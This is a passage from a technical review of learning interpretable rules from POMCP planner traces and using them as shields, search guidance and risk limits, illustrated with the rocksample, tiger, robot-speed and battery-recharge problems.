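| above 0.95, up to 0.97 | sampling at 0.55, 0.88 and 0.95 | 3 |
| above 0.97 | all four samplings | 4 |

No threshold fits every decision, because the rover sampled at 0.55 and declined at 0.70. Any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.88 fits all but one, which is the best possible. If the expert has also required $u \ge 0.80$, the range shrinks to 0.80 to 0.88. XPOMCP then breaks the tie by choosing the value closest to the beliefs at which the rover sampled, which is 0.88.

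Nothing in the solver's input marks sampling at 0.55 as a mistake. The solver sets that decision aside only because the other five outweigh it. If the rover had also sampled at 0.58 and 0.62, a threshold of 0.88 would contradict three decisions, while one of 0.55 would still contradict only two. Without a floor, the solver would then choose 0.55 and treat the two sensible refusals as exceptions. With the floor of 0.80, it would still choose 0.88.

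This can happen with real traces. When Mazzi learned a rule for sampling rocks from a planner with only 4,096 particles and set no minimum for the threshold, the learned threshold was 0.62. The method tolerates occasional mistakes on its own, but if the planner repeats a mistake often enough, only the expert's requirement keeps it out of the rule.

### Choosing among equally good numbers

The tie-break matters whenever a trace allows a wide range of thresholds. *Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2022) calls the rules at the two ends of this range strict and loose. The strict rule lies as close as possible to the beliefs at which the agent took the action, while the loose rule lies as far from them as possible without including beliefs at which the agent did something else. In the rover's case, the strict threshold is 0.88 and the loose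 one is just above 0.70, or 0.80 with the floor. Standard XPOMCP returns the strict rule.

This is the cautious choice for a shield because it permits sampling only at confidences for which the trace has a precedent. The trace has no decision between 0.70 and 0.88, so the planner's real boundary could be anywhere in that interval, and the planner may have been willing to sample at 0.80.

More data narrows the interval between the strict and the loose rule, but ordinary runs may rarely produce beliefs inside it. To steer the planner there, the 2022 paper replaces the environment with a simulated one that can return unlikely observations, as long as they lead to beliefs in that interval, and records what the planner does. In the speed problem, 10 such runs gave a rule about as accurate as one from 60 or more ordinary runs.

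### A rule from a faulty planner

For the tiger problem, the expert's template has a rule for each of the three actions. The agent should listen if its confidence that the treasure is behind each door is at most some threshold, and open a door if its confidence that the treasure is behind it is at least some other threshold. The hard clauses require the same thresholds for both doors, and an opening threshold above 0.9.

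Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied this template to a trace from a badly tuned planner. They had set the exploration constant $c$ to 40 instead of 110, the setting at which nearly a quarter of decisions are wrong. The learned rule was:

- listen if the confidence in both doors is at most 0.847;
- open a door if the confidence that it hides the treasure is at least 0.966.

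The optimal policy opens a door at a confidence of 0.970, so the rule is very close to optimal despite the errors in the trace. This is largely due to the floor of 0.9. The faulty planner opened many doors at confidences of about 0.5 and 0.85, and the floor made the solver treat all of those decisions as exceptions.

The rule doesn't cover confidences between 0.847 and 0.966 because, in the tiger problem, one more matching sound raises the confidence from 0.85 directly to 0.970. POMCP's particles make these values vary slightly, so the beliefs in the trace cluster around 0.85 and 0.970. Any opening threshold between the two clusters would fit equally well, and the tie-break raises it to 0.966, apparently the bottom edge of the upper cluster.

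The supplementary material from Mazzi and colleagues lists a step at which the agent listened at a confidence of 0.8471 and another at which it opened a door at 0.860, so their statement that the trace contains no belief in the gap isn't quite right. Both values look like blurred versions of 0.85. The faulty planner sometimes listened at that confidence and sometimes opened a door, so no listening limit could fit the whole cluster, and the limit that the solver found falls inside the cluster.

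This also helps explain why 1,058 of the 2,659 steps in the trace break the rule. Listening at 0.8471 when the limit is 0.8470 counts as a violation, just as opening a door at 0.5 does.

### Separating near misses from clear violations

To tell these apart, XPOMCP needs a measure of how far a belief lies from a rule. It uses the Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same $k$ states:

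$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no state in common. It always stays in this range, so a cut-off such as 0.1 makes sense whether the problem has two states or thousands.

For example, one belief may give each door a probability of 0.5, and another may give the doors 0.966 and 0.034. The square roots are 0.707 and 0.707 for the first belief, and 0.983 and 0.184 for the second. The differences are 0.276 and 0.523, their squares add up to about 0.349, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.349}/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$. By the same calculation, a belief of 0.860 in one door is about 0.14 away from a belief of 0.966 in that door.

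A rule covers a whole region of beliefs, so the program needs specific beliefs in that region to measure against. It draws random beliefs, keeps the first 1,000 that satisfy the rule, and measures the distance from the step's belief to the nearest one. If that distance is at least the tolerance $\tau$, the program reports the step as an unexpected decision. Mazzi recommends $\tau = 0.1$ as a rule of thumb.

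In the faulty tiger trace, the distances of the 1,058 violations fall into three groups. The first is close to 0 and includes a step where the agent listened at 0.8471. The second is around 0.15 and includes a door opened at 0.860. The third is around 0.4 and includes a door opened at 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.045, the program reported 637 steps and treated the other 421 as near misses. The 637 were exactly the decisions that were wrong under the optimal policy.

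The speed problem is too large to compute an optimal policy, so Mazzi and colleagues inspected the results by hand. With a slightly wrong exploration constant, 33 of 3,500 decisions broke the learned rule, and the program reported four of them at a tolerance of 0.1. In the worst, the robot drove fast when it thought the segment was about equally likely to be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The mildest of the four had a distance of 0.139. The next most serious violation had a distance of 0.041, and in that case the robot gave a 77.5% probability that the segment was clear and less than 3% that it was heavily obstructed. Any tolerance between 0.041 and 0.139 would have picked out the same four decisions.

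A large distance shows only that the planner and the template disagree. If an expert mistakenly wrote that the robot should drive fast when the way is heavily obstructed, the program would list many violations, starting with cases where the robot drove fast with 99% confidence that the way was clear. Someone has to read the list and decide whether to correct the planner or the template.

### The test against an anomaly detector

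Another way to look for odd decisions in a trace is to use a general anomaly detector, which needs no template. Mazzi and colleagues compared XPOMCP with a well-known one, Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and scores a point as anomalous if only a few splits separate it from the rest. They gave it the same pairs of belief and action as XPOMCP but no information about what the pairs meant.

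The test used the tiger problem, where the optimal policy shows which decisions are wrong. The researchers lowered the exploration constant to 85, 65 and 40, and generated 50 traces of 1,000 runs for each value. XPOMCP learned its rules from 5 traces, and the researchers scored it on the other 45. How much each method flags depends on a setting, which is the tolerance for XPOMCP and the expected share of anomalies for Isolation Forest. The researchers tried 100 values of each between 0 and 0.5.

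They scored the methods mainly by F1, which combines two figures. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong decisions that the method flags. The formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

so a method needs both to score well, and a perfect score is 1. Plain accuracy would say little here. When only one decision in 2,500 is wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 99.96% accurate.

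| Exploration constant | Wrong decisions | F1, XPOMCP | F1, Isolation Forest | Time, XPOMCP | Time, Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.979 | 0.020 | 14.3 s | 0.72 s |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 | 0.771 | 14.8 s | 0.71 s |
| 40 | 23.7% | 0.980 | 0.437 | 12.8 s | 0.64 s |

Isolation Forest was about 20 times faster, but this would hardly matter in practice because producing a trace with POMCP takes more than ten times as long as analysing it with XPOMCP.

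Isolation Forest did best at an error rate of 2%, where most of the errors were the agent opening a door without listening at all. The method assumes that errors are rare, which doesn't hold at an error rate of nearly 24%. Its best setting at that rate was to flag half of all decisions.

The score of 0.020 at the lowest error rate is partly due to the test. The best setting for Isolation Forest was an expected error share of 1%, about 25 times the true error rate. If it flags 1% of decisions and only 0.04% are wrong, at most one flag in 25 can be correct, and F1 can't rise above about 0.08 even if it finds every error. The test used 100 evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.5, so zero was the only setting close to 0.04%.

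The researchers also chose each method's best setting on the same 45 traces they used to report the scores, which inflates both methods' scores. Average precision avoids this problem because it covers the whole range of settings, and it gives the same ranking. XPOMCP scored at least 0.986 at every error rate, while Isolation Forest scored 0.057, 0.539 and 0.333.

The advantage comes from the template, and Mazzi and colleagues say they designed the comparison to show the value of such expert knowledge. In the tiger problem, though, the template contains most of the answer, because it has the same form as the optimal policy and requires confidence above 0.9 to open a door. The wrong decisions in the faulty trace described above seem to have been openings at about 0.5 and about 0.85. A one-line check for doors opened below 0.9 would have found them without a solver. The test therefore supports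 the claim that expert knowledge helps a great deal in finding bad decisions. It is weaker evidence that the numbers the solver adds are useful, and those numbers matter more in problems where the expert can't name a good threshold in advance.

### From rule to shield

A learned rule can also stop bad decisions before they happen. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), the shield consists of the learned rules, 1,000 sample beliefs that satisfy them, a tolerance and a fallback action. Before each real step, the program goes through the agent's actions and permits an action if any of the following holds:

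1. The shield has no rule for the action.
2. The current belief satisfies the rule for the action.
3. The current belief breaks the rule, but its distance from the nearest sample belief is less than the tolerance.

If this leaves no action, the program permits only the fallback action. POMCP then runs its search as usual and chooses the permitted action with the highest estimated value.

For example, a rover might be standing on the only rock with a confidence of 0.60, when the learned threshold for sampling is 0.88 and the tolerance is 0.10. The shield permits moving and checking because it has no rules for them. It blocks sampling because 0.60 is below the threshold and the distance between the two values, about 0.23, exceeds the tolerance. The planner then checks the rock again or drives on, whichever it estimates to be better.

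The shield allows this tolerance because a template is only an approximation and a trace never covers every belief. Mazzi and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows high speed when the probability of a collision is below 5%. The shield should certainly block high speed at 40%, but at 5.2% factors that the template leaves out may justify it. As a result, the shield will permit some actions at a lower confidence than the written rule requires.

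A fallback action is necessary only if every action has a rule. In the speed problem, the shield restricts only driving fast, so the robot can always choose a lower speed. In the tiger problem, all three actions have rules, and with a tolerance of zero, an agent whose confidence fell between 0.847 and 0.966 would have no permitted action. Mazzi and colleagues made listening the fallback. They suggest that most problems have a similar option, such as waiting for more information or taking a small but safe reward. The program doesn't test the fallback against any rule, so the fallback's safety depends entirely on the designer's judgement.

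A shield of this kind is meant to leave the choice of action to the planner, but how much choice remains depends on how many actions have rules. With the tiger rule above and a tolerance of 0.10, an agent with a belief of 0.5 or 0.85 may only listen, and an agent with a belief of 0.970 may only open the door it believes hides the treasure. The agent rarely reaches any other belief, so the shield determines nearly every action and the planner's search hardly matters. This would explain why the shielded agent earned the same return however badly the researchers had tuned the planner.

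The program removes forbidden actions only at the first step of the search. Each simulation starts from a single particle, in which the rock is either valuable or worthless, so it has no belief that the program could compare with a rule. The shield adds little computation because the belief stays the same until the next real observation, which lets the program compute the permitted actions once per step. The search also has fewer actions to try. Mazzi and colleagues found the extra running time negligible.

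The drawback is that the planner doesn't account for the shield's future decisions. A rover may drive to a distant rock because many simulations ended with a valuable sample there. If its confidence is still too low when it arrives, the shield will block the sampling, and the rover will have made the trip without collecting anything from that rock. Sheng and colleagues' shield can also act inside the simulations, because it needs only the set of states the agent might be in, whereas a rule with a confidence threshold needs their probabilities.

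## Learning rules with less help from an expert

XPOMCP's solver can fill in the numbers in a template but can't change its form, so Mazzi had to revise the template for the speed problem by hand. In *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP* (2023), Mazzi, Meli and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect users to supply such rules, because even experts can hardly write accurate ones for complex problems. They asked the expert only for a list of features, such as the distance to a rock and the probability that it is valuable, and had a program search for the rules.

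### Searching for the shortest rule

This kind of search is called inductive logic programming. The program, ILASP, takes background knowledge (mainly the range of each variable), a set of candidate rules and a set of examples. Each candidate has an action as its conclusion and conditions on the features, as in "sample a rock if the distance to it is zero". ILASP looks for the shortest rules that explain as many examples as possible. For rocksample, the largest search covered about 29,500 candidates.

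A planner's traces contain mistakes, so no short rule will fit every example. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), which uses ILASP to learn a different kind of model, gives each example a penalty for being left unexplained. An example with a finite penalty behaves like a soft clause in XPOMCP, and one with an infinite penalty behaves like a hard clause. ILASP minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties for the examples they don't explain. If every penalty is 1, two extra conditions lower the total only if they explain more than two further examples.

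### From one decision to a training example

Meli and colleagues explain the examples with a 2 × 2 grid and two rocks. The rover starts one cell south of rock 1, and each rock has a 50% chance of being valuable. The rover checks rock 1, which raises the rock's chance of being valuable to 80%, then moves north onto it and samples it.

To turn the last decision into an example, the program translates the belief into features. Rock 1 is at distance 0 and 80% likely to be valuable, rock 2 is at distance 1 and 50% likely, and the rover has sampled nothing yet. The example pairs this context with one action that the rules should produce, sampling rock 1, and one that they should not, sampling rock 2. The program also creates an example for each action the rover did not take, such as moving east, and marks it as one to exclude in this context. Steps at which the rover did something other than sample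 therefore also contribute to the rule for sampling.

From these three steps, ILASP learned the rule that the rover should sample a rock whenever it is on one. This rule covers all the sampling examples without a confidence condition. The rover sampled every rock it stood on, so a condition on the probability would have made the rule longer without covering any more examples. A shield built from this rule would permit sampling at any confidence. ILASP can learn a confidence threshold only from traces in which the rover sometimes stands on a doubtful rock and does not sample it.

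### The learned rule for sampling

For the full problem, the researchers ran POMCP 1,000 times on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks, using 32,768 particles. They kept only the runs with at least an average return, on the assumption that these contained better decisions. This left 492 runs and 8,487 examples for each action. Producing the runs took about 12 minutes and learning the rules took about 6. Under the learned rule, the rover should sample a rock if:

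- the rock is its current target;
- it is standing on the rock;
- it has not sampled the rock yet;
- the rock is at least 90% likely to be valuable.

*From POMDP executions to policy specifications* (Meli, Mazzi and colleagues, 2022) had already reported this rule. The rule describes what this planner did with a penalty of 10 for a worthless rock, and doesn't show that 90% is the right figure.

Another rule tells a rover standing on an unsampled rock to check it again if the recorded probability is 80% or less. In the 2023 version, the program rounds probabilities down to a multiple of ten, so a recorded 80% means anything from 80% up to 90%. The rules for checking and sampling therefore meet at 90%. Rounding also limits the learned threshold to multiples of ten, whereas XPOMCP's solver can return a value such as 0.966. Finer steps are possible but may slow the program down.

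Overall, the rules explained more than 73% of the examples. In Meli and colleagues' 2024 paper, the figures for individual actions include 85% for checking and only 65% for sampling. (The paper calls these the shares *not* covered, but its method uses higher figures to identify more reliable rules, which makes sense only for coverage.) An example counts against the sampling rule if the rover sampled at 70%, but also if it was on its target at 95% and did something else, so the coverage figure doesn't show how often the planner took more risk than the rule allows.

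Meli and colleagues repeated the learning with random subsets of the runs and found that 20% of them were enough to produce exactly the same sampling rule. With 20% of the runs, the other rules differed from their final versions by 41% on average, measured by the conditions they did not share. They stopped changing only when 80% of the runs were used.

The expert still influences the rules a good deal by choosing the features. Meli and colleagues argue that most features come straight from the problem definition, since a simulator for rocksample must already represent distances and rock values. "Target" is an exception, which they added because it makes the rules shorter. They labelled it by looking ahead in each trace to the rock that the rover eventually sampled. ILASP can't create such a concept itself.

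A learned rule can also fit the traces and still be useless as a restriction. In a second problem, a robot has to reach a goal before its battery runs out, and it can recharge at stations on the way. ILASP learned that the robot should advance if the next station or the goal is at most four steps away, which is always the case in this problem.

### Steering the search instead of blocking actions

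Mazzi, Meli and colleagues used these rules as "soft guidance" for POMCP's search instead of as a shield. When the search reaches a new node, the program finds which actions the rules recommend there and records each one as if the search had already tried it 10 times with a good return, equal to the exploration constant $c$.

Suppose $c$ is 20 and the rules recommend an action whose real average return is −5. After 90 real simulations of that action, its recorded average is

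$$\frac{10 \times 20 + 90 \times (-5)}{100} = -2.5$$

and after 990 it is −4.75. The head start fades as real results come in, so POMCP still converges to the optimal choice if the number of simulations goes to infinity.

The 2024 version also applies the rules to the random actions that complete each simulation. The chance of drawing an action is proportional to its weight. A recommended action's weight is its rule's coverage, and every other action gets the lowest coverage of any rule, so no action has a weight of zero. For example, sampling has a weight of 65 when the rules recommend it, and an action they don't recommend has a weight of 57.

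The guidance helped most on large grids, where the planner has to look further ahead. The 2023 rules came from 12 × 12 grids, and on a 24 × 24 grid they almost doubled POMCP's average return. On 12 × 12 grids they raised it by at most 15 to 20%, and hardly at all with 2,048 particles or fewer. Mazzi, Meli and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement with few particles to the rougher belief, which makes a condition such as "at least 90%" less meaningful.

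The 2024 version raised the average return on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks from 9.83 to 13.99. Silver and Veness's handwritten hints did better, at 16.32, but took about 34 seconds per step instead of 16. These hints use the number of times the rover has checked a rock, which the learned rules can't express because they refer only to the current situation.

Soft guidance can't guarantee safety, because the search can override it. If a rover is 60% sure a rock is worth sampling and its simulations happen to favour sampling, it will sample the rock even if the rule advises against it. A shield is most useful when the planner's estimates are wrong, but soft guidance still leaves the decision to those estimates.

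It is also difficult to turn the learned rules into prohibitions. The traces show that the planner usually didn't sample below 90%, but not that sampling there would have been unacceptable. Another action may just have been slightly better. Meli and colleagues note that learning a hard constraint requires negative examples, which mark conditions that must never occur and typically come from domain experts, but their method uses no such examples.

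### What happens when the runs are poor

Meli and colleagues generated another 1,000 runs with only 1,024 particles to see how much a bad rule could hurt. The sampling threshold fell from 90% to 70%. The rover chose its target by distance alone, and the rules recommended another check on a rock only at 40% or below. At 60%, they recommended neither checking nor sampling.

With soft guidance, these rules left POMCP's return almost unchanged, apart from a slightly larger drop on bigger grids. When the researchers tried a strict version that allowed only recommended actions in the random part of each simulation, the return fell dramatically. The strict version restricted simulated actions, whereas a shield restricts real ones, so this is not quite a test of a bad shield. But it shows why the researchers preferred to give rules that might be wrong only a weak influence.

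An earlier test by Mazzi and colleagues gave more favourable results. They learned one set of rules from runs with below-average returns and another from runs with 2,048 particles. On grids smaller than 18 × 18, the guided planner lost less than 14% on average compared with ordinary POMCP. On the 24 × 24 grid, it gained about 50%, probably because even mediocre rules send the rover towards rocks.

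This protection also depends on the planner. Meli and colleagues used the bad rules to compute the lower estimate in DESPOT, a planner that guides its search with a lower and an upper estimate of each belief's value. The rules did little harm when the upper estimate was good, but they reduced the return significantly when it was crude.

For a shield, the change in the threshold is more worrying than the change in return. The threshold stayed at 90% with a fifth of the good runs but fell to 70% with a full set of poor runs. A stable threshold therefore doesn't show that the planner was careful. Soft guidance can compensate for much of this error, but a shield with the 70% rule would permit every sample between 70% and 90% that the original rule would block.

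### Asking the planner about borderline beliefs

Inductive logic programming reduces the work of writing rules. Active XPOMCP, a 2022 method, reduces the number of runs by steering the planner towards beliefs between the strict and the loose rule. It still needs a template from an expert, and its rules serve as a shield.

The program solves another MAX-SMT problem to find an informative belief that the agent can reach, because the agent may be unable to reach a belief halfway between the two rules. After each run, the program updates both rules. It stops when the remaining interval for every blank is narrower than 0.02.

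Mazzi and colleagues tested this on a rule template with four blanks for driving fast. The two blanks in the combined condition on clear and lightly obstructed segments are hard to set from ordinary runs, and poor values make the shield perform badly. The shielded robot reached its best return after 10 runs with Active XPOMCP, compared with 35 with standard XPOMCP. Between 10 and 30 runs, its return was up to 264% higher with the active method.

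Its rules also matched the planner's decisions somewhat better, with a maximum F1 score of 0.79 against 0.71. In the remaining errors, the rule predicted high speed but the robot drove slowly, so a shield with this rule would permit high speed in some situations where the planner avoided it. This does no harm while the planner chooses well, but the shield wouldn't block the planner if it wrongly chose high speed in those situations.

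### Symbolic rules for planners in 2025 and 2026

*Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) extended soft guidance, in which the rules only steer the search, to actions that the agent repeats for several steps. ILASP learns when to start such an action and when to continue it. For example, the rover should start moving east if a rock in its row lies to the east and is more than 70% likely to be valuable, and it should continue while this remains true. The planner doesn't have to consult the rules at every step, which saves time. On rocksample, the return with POMCP was similar to that with the 2024 rules. The rover seldom checks or samples several times in a row, so the method learns rules only for movement and reuses the 90% sampling rule from 2024.

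Borys and Stepanova (2026) do use learned rules to exclude options. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, they taught a simulated robot to build towers from blocks. Their program, Popper, learned which material belongs at each level, what counts as a tower and where towers may stand. A planner then discarded any sequence of moves that broke these rules. The training data included towers labelled as invalid, which are the negative examples that a planner's traces lack. The program needed 243 demonstrations on average to learn all the rules correctly, or 77 when the researchers chose them by hand. The block world is deterministic and the robot sees all of it, so the planner doesn't have to track a belief or limit risk.

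*EvoPlan* (2026) is closer to a shield for real conditions. It extracts rules from driving logs, such as stopping at red lights and keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles, and uses them to restrict policies that did not produce the logs. In tests with pedestrian-style navigation, the shield removed the least safe runs rather than shifting the average. The rules limit measured quantities such as distance and speed, but don't set a minimum probability that an action will turn out well.

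*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with a firm limit on risk. A program queries a planner for its actions after various histories and generalises the results into a finite-state controller, a small machine that chooses each action from its current internal state and the latest observation. A model checker then computes the exact probability that the controller avoids every bad state. If this probability is too low, the checker returns sequences that end in a bad state, and the program looks for a point where the controller's action differed from the planner's.

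In one example, a robot on a grid must stay safe with a probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The first controller always moves right, so it drives off the grid within four moves with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. After another round of questions, the program finds a controller with four internal states that moves right three times and then alternates between two safe cells. All three moves succeed with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, which is above the required 0.7.

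This method gives a guarantee before deployment, provided that the model of the world is correct. Its search may never finish, because the general problem is undecidable. The finished controller replaces the planner rather than just restricting it as a shield would, and the controller contains no readable condition such as "at least 90% likely to be valuable".

Recent shields with firm limits derive them from a model of the world rather than from learned rules. Heck and colleagues assume the designer knows the whole model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the transition probabilities from experience, with a margin for error, and guarantees safety with high confidence both during and after training.

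None of these methods both learns the form of a rule about beliefs and enforces a hard limit on risk. A designer could get partway there by using ILASP to find the conditions for sampling, replacing the learned 90% with a blank, and giving the result to XPOMCP as a template that includes a minimum confidence as a hard clause. The expert would not have to guess the form of the rule, but someone would still have to choose the minimum confidence.

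## Measuring the risk of an action

A minimum confidence works well as a limit when a single probability settles the matter, as it does for a rock that is either valuable or worthless. It works less well when the world may be in several states with different chances of harm, or when the harm comes several steps after the decision. For these cases, Mazzi and colleagues write the limit in terms of risk. They define the risk of an action as the probability that taking it from the current belief leads to an undesired state, such as a collision or an empty battery:

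$$\text{risk}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr(\text{undesired state} \mid s, a)$$

The designer decides which states are undesired. In the rover's problem, the risk of sampling is one minus the rover's confidence, so a confidence threshold of 0.88 is the same as a risk limit of 12%.

### What expected reward leaves out

The problem of choosing a speed shows how risk and expected reward can come apart. For each stretch of the path, the robot earns the length of the stretch in metres, multiplied by 1 at slow speed, 2 at medium speed and 3 at high speed. A collision costs 100. Mazzi gives the collision probabilities:

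| Segment | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Lightly obstructed | 0 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| Heavily obstructed | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Suppose the robot is certain that the next stretch is clear, and the stretch is 1.4 metres long, the longest on the path. Driving slowly earns 1.4 every time. Driving fast earns 4.2, but the 2.8% chance of a collision reduces that by 2.8 on average, which also leaves 1.4. A planner that maximises expected reward would therefore rate the two speeds equally, even though driving fast would cause about 28 collisions in 1,000 crossings.

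The collision rate can also change abruptly with the penalty. On this stretch, medium speed earns 2.8 with no risk. High speed would earn the same if the penalty were 50, and more if it were lower. Lowering the penalty from just above 50 to just below it would therefore raise the collision rate on long clear stretches from zero to 2.8%.

With the published penalty of 100, driving fast never has the highest expected reward, even on a stretch that is certainly clear. The planner still drove fast when it was confident enough, including at its correct setting. Its simulations may have missed some of the rare collisions, or the program may have used rewards other than the published ones. In either case, nobody could have determined the robot's actual collision risk from the reward function.

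### A 5% limit on collisions

The risk of driving fast is a weighted average of the three probabilities in the last column:

$$\text{risk} = 0.028\,p_{\text{clear}} + 0.11\,p_{\text{light}} + 0.25\,p_{\text{heavy}}$$

The weights come from the belief, so the risk changes with each sensor reading. After every stretch, the sensor reports either obstacles or no obstacles. It reports none with probability 0.56 in a clear segment, 0.21 in a lightly obstructed one and 0.14 in a heavily obstructed one. If the robot starts with equal probabilities and then gets several readings of "no obstacles" in the same segment, Bayes' rule gives:

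| Readings of "no obstacles" | Clear | Light | Heavy | Risk of driving fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 12.9% |
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.231 | 0.154 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 0.831 | 0.117 | 0.052 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 3.5% |

More readings can bring the risk closer to 2.8% but never below it, because driving fast is slightly dangerous even in a clear segment.

A risk-aware rule is a rule whose template contains a limit on risk as a hard clause. For the speed problem, the template is the same as before except for its last part, where a limit on risk replaces the minimum of 0.9 for $x_1$:

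$$\text{fast} \iff p_{\text{clear}} \ge x_1 \ \text{ or } \ p_{\text{heavy}} \le x_2, \qquad \text{where } \text{risk}(x_1,\ 1-x_1-x_2,\ x_2) < 0.05$$

The expert now only has to say that a 5% chance of a collision is too high, rather than guess how sure the robot should be that the way is clear. The collision model turns this limit into a clause that constrains the two blanks. Many pairs of numbers satisfy the clause, and the solver chooses among them as before. The clause limits the risk only at the one belief where both of the rule's conditions just hold, so it does not cover every belief that the rule permits.

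The solver learned a rule from a planner whose exploration constant was set to 90 instead of the correct 103. Under this rule, the robot should drive fast if the segment is at least 91.0% likely to be clear or at most 1.1% likely to be heavily obstructed. The risk is 3.7% at the belief where both conditions just hold, which is stricter than the 5% limit alone would require. The robot in the example would meet the limit after two readings of "no obstacles" but satisfy the learned rule only after the third.

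The risk formula also gives a second way to judge the four decisions that XPOMCP reported as unexpected in this trace. Their collision risks were 12.9%, 12.8%, 7.3% and 6.8%. Mazzi and colleagues also list four milder violations, with risks between 4.3% and 5.1%. The program ranked decisions by their distance from the rule, without using the collision probabilities, but the four it reported as unexpected were still the riskiest of the eight listed.

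The researchers repeated the analysis with the exploration constant at other values:

| Exploration constant | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Risk where both conditions just hold | Unexpected decisions | Failed runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0.911 | 0.007 | 3.6% | 2 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.910 | 0.011 | 3.7% | 4 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.898 | 0.027 | 4.0% | 51 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.828 | 0.070 | 5.2% | 171 | 31 |

The risks in this table follow from the formula above. Mazzi and colleagues report lower risks, from 3.1% to 4.6%, apparently because they used the medium-speed figure of 0.056 for lightly obstructed segments. With the correct figure, the last rule slightly exceeds its limit.

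As the tuning gets worse, the learned rule becomes looser because the solver fits it to a riskier planner. The number of unexpected decisions rises from 2 to 51, while the risk that the rule allows rises by less than half a percentage point. Unexpected decisions also outnumber failed runs at every setting. Even at a risk of 13%, about seven out of eight fast moves end without a collision, so searching the trace for risky decisions can reveal a fault that counting crashes would miss.

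### Preventing a failure several steps ahead

A collision follows immediately from driving too fast, but in the second problem a failure can come several steps after the mistake. A robot follows a path of 35 segments with a battery that holds 10 units. Crossing a segment uses one unit with probability 0.8 and none otherwise. Recharging stations lie three to six segments apart, and each recharge reduces the reward by 5. The robot receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 100 for running out of energy away from a station. It can check its battery level, but the reading is correct only 90% of the time and is otherwise too high or too low.

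Between stations, the robot can only move or check its battery. If the battery is nearly empty, moving can leave the robot stranded, but a rule against moving would come too late because the robot has no good alternative. It has to prevent the failure at the previous station, so Mazzi and colleagues wrote a rule about recharging, based on the probability that the robot will reach the next station if it leaves now.

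For a station three segments away, this probability depends on the battery as follows:

- With three or more units, the robot always arrives, because each segment uses at most one.
- With two units, it fails only if the first two segments both use one, which happens with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The chance of success is 0.36.
- With one unit, it succeeds only if neither of the first two segments uses any energy, which happens with probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

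The third segment makes no difference in the last two cases, because a robot that arrives with an empty battery can recharge at once. More generally, a robot with $n$ units and a station $d$ segments away arrives if the first $d-1$ segments use at most $n-1$ units. With five units and six segments to go, for example, the chance of arriving is $1 - 0.8^5$, about 67%.

If $b_i$ is the probability that the battery holds $i$ units, the overall chance of success for a distance of three is

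$$\text{success} = 0.04\,b_1 + 0.36\,b_2 + \sum_{i=3}^{10} b_i$$

Under the template, the robot should recharge if and only if it is at a station and its chance of reaching the next station without recharging is below a threshold $u$. Each distance to the next station has its own formula for this chance, but $u$ is the same for all of them, so the accepted risk does not depend on the distance.

The learned threshold was about 0.99, so the robot should leave without recharging only if its risk of getting stranded is about 1% or less. Suppose it assigns a small probability $q$ to having only two units and the remaining probability to having at least three. The risk is then $0.64q$, so the rule requires a recharge once $q$ exceeds about 1.6%.

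The threshold hardly changed when the researchers mistuned the planner. It was 0.9897 at the correct exploration constant of 60, 0.9899 at 20 and 0.9897 at 5. As the constant fell, failed runs out of 100 rose from 0 to 1 and then 11, and unexpected decisions rose from 6 to 25 and then 322. In 122 of those 322 decisions, the robot had recharged two or more times at the same station, which wastes reward but does not endanger the robot. The template sets no minimum for $u$, so the stable threshold came from the traces alone. But in rocksample, the learned threshold fell to 0.62 when Mazzi set no minimum.

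Mazzi and colleagues report that the resulting shield forces the robot to recharge when its chance of success is too low. A shield can do this only by blocking the alternatives, moving on and checking. Their published procedure permits every action without a rule, and the only rule here is for recharging, so the program presumably includes a further step that removes the other actions.

The calculation is simple because the robot has only one way forward and makes no choice that affects its energy use before the next station. If the path branched, the chance of success would depend on which branch the robot took. The designer would then need to search over future actions, as in Jansen and colleagues' shields.

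### From one action to a whole run

Small risks accumulate over repeated actions, as with the shortcuts with a 1% risk that an absolute shield permits. If a robot takes 20 actions, each with an independent 5% risk of failure, the probability of at least one failure is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%.

The total risk can be lower than 64% when failures share a cause. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would make any of the 20 actions fail. The total risk is then only 5%, because either every action would fail or none would. After the first action succeeds, a robot that updates its belief would conclude that the fault is absent and that the remaining 19 actions carry no risk. The 64% figure holds whenever each action has a 5% risk under the robot's updated belief, given that no earlier action has failed.

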